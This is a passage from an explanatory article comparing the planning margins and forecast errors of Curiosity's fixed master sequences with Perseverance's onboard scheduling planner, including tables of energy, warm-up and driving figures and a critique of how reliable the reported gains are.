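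For a team that keeps separate margins, a few idle minutes in every block can be less harmful than the overruns that smaller margins would allow. Protecting each activity at 90% instead of 99% would free another 52 minutes, but at least one activity would overrun its block on 41% of sols instead of 5%. Gaines and colleagues explain that an overrun can cancel the next activity and any others that depend on it, and that the team may then have to spend part of the next planning cycle working out what happened.

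### What Curiosity left unused

In a 2016 case study, Gaines and colleagues compared forecasts with results on Curiosity, which followed fixed master sequences. They chose three campaigns of driving and remote observation, covering 67 sols. They reviewed each sol's plan, the staff's written reports and the telemetry, and interviewed 13 scientists and engineers. They left out sampling campaigns, so the results may not apply to that work.

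Activities rarely overran, so most of the margin and cleanup time in the sequences became idle time, with the computer on but doing nothing useful. Overestimates of how long the activities themselves would take added less idle time.

Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, give the averages per sol for plans of different lengths:

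| Length of plan | Computer on, forecast | Computer on, actual | Energy, forecast | Energy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sol | 635 minutes | 611 minutes | 2,438 Wh | 2,216 Wh |
| Two sols | 557 minutes | 537 minutes | 2,267 Wh | 2,094 Wh |
| Three sols | 541 minutes | 519 minutes | 2,164 Wh | 1,988 Wh |

The forecasts of computer time look accurate because they included the margins, and the rover stayed awake through the margins whether it needed them or not. In one-sol plans, the energy forecasts were too high by 222 watt-hours per sol. By the researchers' rule of thumb, an hour of driving or remote observation takes 200 watt-hours, so the error equaled the energy for a little more than an hour of either activity.

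The team overestimated heating by much more. Thermal tables specify how long each device needs to warm up. They take a lot of effort to produce, so the team used only a few for the whole Martian year. Each table was based on the coldest conditions of the period it covered, and the rover was usually warmer than that.

| Campaign | Sols | Warm-up time, forecast | Warm-up time, actual | Estimated spare capacity |
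|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 11 hours | 4 hours | 72 hours |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 30 hours | 9 hours | 62 hours |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 36 hours | 12 hours | 70 hours |

These errors made the battery forecasts too low. On sol 949, the team predicted a minimum charge of 44%, close to the 40% limit, but the battery never fell below 63%. Forecasts for plans of several sols could drift further because errors built up until the battery was full both in the forecast and in reality.

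The engineers had reason to be cautious, since a plan that used more energy than expected could drain the battery too far. They also had trouble refining their estimates because the rover reported only its total power use, even when a camera, a heater and the computer were all running. The researchers had to estimate each activity's share with a statistical model, so their totals are more reliable than their breakdowns.

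Cautious data forecasts mean the team gets fewer pictures. On sol 957, the team limited the images taken after a drive so that the data needed for the next plan would reach Earth in time. Compared with the forecast, the rover collected 38 megabits less of this critical data and the radio passes carried 65 megabits more. The rover could probably have sent more or better pictures, but if the critical data had arrived late, the team could have lost much of the next plan.

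An onboard choice caused some of the largest errors in forecasting data volume. During the Pahrump Hills drives, a camera under the rover filmed the ground, and its software saved a frame only when the view had changed enough. The number of frames depended on the terrain and the length of the drive, so the team allowed for far more data than the camera produced. The team also dropped several activities from the plans for sols 792 to 795 because it was worried about the total data volume. The study describes this as reasonable because the forecasts for high-priority data were closer. Still, the case shows that a team can end up with larger reserves when software makes a choice that people can't forecast well.

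### How much of the waste came from the forecasts

The estimates of spare capacity add up to 204 hours, or about three hours per sol, but they don't measure how much science was lost. The researchers converted unused energy to hours of work at 200 watt-hours per hour, and counted every two hours of idle computer time as one more hour. They checked that the rover had enough unused daylight for the extra work.

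Even with perfect forecasts, the team could not have filled all those hours. The campaigns took place in the warmer part of the Martian year, and energy rarely limited them. Waiting for decisions from Earth cost more. By the study's count, 32 of the 67 sols made little direct progress toward the campaigns' goals:

- On 13, the rover had to make drives that the team had not originally planned.
- On 12, it had already driven, and the team had not yet seen the new location.
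- On four, the team postponed campaign work because of a problem or a conflict with other observations.
- On three, the rover did very little because the team had run out of time to prepare commands.

An onboard planner that only changes the timing of approved activities would not have solved most of these problems. It could have recovered idle margins and avoided unnecessary heating, but it could not have picked a rock for the laser or written a missing command sequence.

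The interviews suggest that forecasts still mattered on busier sols. The engineers who led the planning shifts agreed that errors in the power forecast hurt productivity more than errors in any other resource forecast. They described removing activities to stay within a predicted battery limit, then learning from telemetry that the activities would have fit. These accounts cover a wider range of seasons and work than the three campaigns, but they don't show how often this happened.

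### Perseverance's results

By September 25, 2025, Perseverance had used its onboard planner for 384 plans covering 656 sols. According to Chien, the rover drove 17.4 kilometers, took more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores in that time. These totals show that the planner works in daily use, but they don't show how much the rover would have done without it.

Gaines estimates that the planner added nearly 800 meters of driving in its first year, and as much as 75 meters to a single drive. The rover drove about 13 kilometers in the planner's first 429 sols, so 800 meters would be a gain of roughly 7%. The rover averaged 80 meters an hour during the Rapid Traverse campaign. At that speed, 75 meters takes about 56 minutes, which is a plausible gain for a drive that no longer has to wait for its scheduled start.

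The planner may also have improved some measurements. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, has a minimum working temperature and a narrower range in which it works best. Under the master sequence, the team allowed so much time for heating that the instrument had often warmed past that range when the observation began. The planner can start heating later on a warm sol, or begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready. However, Waldram lists SHERLOC among the hardware that does not tolerate flexible heating well, because its lowest and highest permitted temperatures are close together.

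Chien considers the time saved during sampling campaigns a more valuable benefit. A campaign takes many sols, and if the battery runs low, the team may have to spend one of them recharging. A rover that finishes each plan with more energy needs fewer recharging sols and can reach the next step sooner.

The evidence for these benefits varies:

| Reported benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Longer drives | An estimate of about 800 meters in the first year, published without a method |
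| Lower energy use | A general statement, with no total for the energy saved |
| Better SHERLOC measurements | An explanation of the cause, with no comparison of results |
| Atmospheric observations at better times | Individual examples |
| Fewer sols spent recharging | An explanation, with no count |
| Extra observations from optional activities | A count of the activities that ran |

Only the last row is a direct count, and the team might have included some of those observations in a fixed plan anyway.

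### Testing the comparison

All these figures come from people who built or deployed the planner. They have the best access to the data but also an interest in the planner's success, and no outside group has repeated the analysis. There is also no control group, because the mission didn't alternate between the planner and master sequences on similar sols.

The engineers can measure when a drive started and how far it went. To calculate the distance gained, they also have to estimate when it would have started under a master sequence. A good estimate would use the timeline the team would have written, including its margins. If the engineers assumed a more cautious timeline, they would overstate the gain.

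A comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would be even less reliable, because the terrain and the science goals also changed. The totals that Waldram and Chien report for two dates in 2025 show how much these can matter, since the planner was in use throughout:

| | October 2023 to January 29, 2025 | January 29 to September 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sols | 429 | 227 |
| Distance driven per sol | 30 meters | 19 meters |
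| Activities requested by people, per sol | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 4 |

Driving fell by more than a third, while the rate of collecting cores nearly doubled. The rover was doing different work in different places, so the drop in driving isn't evidence that the planner had become worse at it. These differences could easily hide a 7% gain or create a false one.

Staff also become faster with practice. Curiosity's planning shifts fell from 16 hours at the start of the mission to 10 by the Pahrump Hills campaign and 9.5 by Artist's Drive, without an onboard planner, because the team gained experience and better ground tools. Perseverance's team had similar advantages, and it introduced new planning software and trained more than 150 people shortly before the onboard planner took over. Its average shift of 6.5 hours is therefore weak evidence about the planner's effect, and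 is still longer than the mission's five-hour goal.

Scientific discoveries are even harder to attribute to the planner. In July 2024, Perseverance collected a sample called Sapphire Canyon, which may contain signs of ancient microbial life. Chien notes that the planner was in control on the sols when the rover collected the sample and took the supporting measurements. This shows that the team can do complicated and important work with the planner. But people chose the rock, and the rover might well have collected the same sample under a master sequence.

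In a stronger test, one group of engineers would write master sequences for a random selection of plans before seeing the results. Simulations could then run both versions with the temperatures and activity durations that the rover recorded. In their earlier work with sols 385 to 410, the testers did roughly the reverse by giving the planner old plans that had run under master sequences. Both methods are imperfect because a rover that starts driving earlier meets different temperatures and may stop on different ground.

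The gains also have to justify the cost of the software. Development began in 2016, seven years before the planner entered regular use. Gaines reports that the planner has 45,000 lines of code, about 5% of the rover's flight software, and that five anomalies in the first year involved flaws in it. A future mission could reuse much of this work, so its software might cost considerably less.

### Why saved energy can still be lost

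Perseverance's planner saves energy on Mars, but people on Earth decide what goes into the next plan. If they forecast that the battery will fall below 40%, they have to remove an activity, even if the rover would have enough energy for it. The onboard planner can't restore an activity that is missing from the plan file.

On Curiosity's sol 949, the forecast minimum battery charge was 4 percentage points above the limit, and the actual minimum was 23 points above it. The planning team did not have to drop anything for lack of energy that sol, but if they had wanted to add an activity that used 10 points, the forecast would have ruled it out. An onboard planner would have worked from the actual charge, but it could have used the extra energy only if the team had sent the rover something else to do.

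The battery's capacity also limits how much saved energy carries over to the next plan. Suppose the battery gains one watt-hour per minute while the rover sleeps, and would normally be full three hours before handover. If the planner saves 120 watt-hours during the day, the battery fills two hours earlier, but the next plan starts with the same charge. If the battery would otherwise have been 50 watt-hours short of full at handover, the next plan starts with 50 more watt-hours and the other 70 can't be stored.

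Cautious forecasts lead planners to schedule too little work. The battery then fills up, and the rover wastes whatever its generator produces after that. Most of Perseverance's weekend plans end with the battery at a high charge, which suggests that this happens often.

Waldram suggests reconciling the mission's different power models, adding more optional activities and letting the battery fall to a lower charge. A lower charge leaves more room to store energy overnight, but less protection if the forecast is wrong. Optional activities avoid this trade-off, although the team can't be sure they will run.

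Saved energy will become more valuable as the rover ages. The plutonium in its generator decays, so the power supply shrinks every year, while the motors still need just as much heat in winter. A saving that now only fills the battery sooner might allow an extra drive several years from now.

### Better forecasts and simpler changes

More accurate ground forecasts would reduce waste without giving the rover any new choices, because every start time would still be fixed. In the five-activity example, cutting the standard deviation from 10 minutes to 5 would reduce the separate margins from a total of 116 minutes to 58. That saves nearly as much time as sharing the original margins. Sharing the margins as well would reduce the total to 26 minutes.

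Heating seems a good place to start improving predictions, because Curiosity's team forecast 77 hours of warm-ups in the three campaigns and the rover needed 25. Thermal tables for shorter periods would remove part of this error but give the engineers more work. Interviewees in the 2016 study also asked for better resource models, but some thought the rover should manage its own resources, since it can measure its actual temperatures and battery charge.

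Some uncertainty would remain no matter how good the models became. A better model can correct a consistent overestimate, but it can't predict how much a wheel will slip on a particular patch of sand or how well an image will compress.

The two approaches also support each other. Because Perseverance's planner can extend a warm-up that proves too short, engineers can use temperature forecasts closer to what they expect. Better forecasts make room for more work in the plan, using energy that the planner would otherwise reserve unnecessarily.

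Curiosity's team has also found ways to save energy that need less autonomy. In 2025, JPL reported that the rover now combines tasks it used to do separately, and can end its day early if it finishes ahead of schedule. Combining tasks shortens the time the computer has to be on. If planners choose the combinations before uplink, they can simulate them like any other part of the plan.

Going to sleep early is one of the easiest onboard choices to forecast, because it does not change which activities run or their order. If an idle computer draws 60 watts, sleeping 20 minutes sooner saves 20 watt-hours. The main uncertainty is how much extra charge the next plan will start with, and having more charge than predicted is safe.

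A rover that keeps its fixed start times and goes to sleep after the last activity recovers only part of the wasted time. In the five-activity example with separate margins, it would recover an average of 23 of the 116 idle minutes. The other 93 fall between activities. To combine those into one useful period, the rover has to start the later activities early, and the team has to accept a range of start times.
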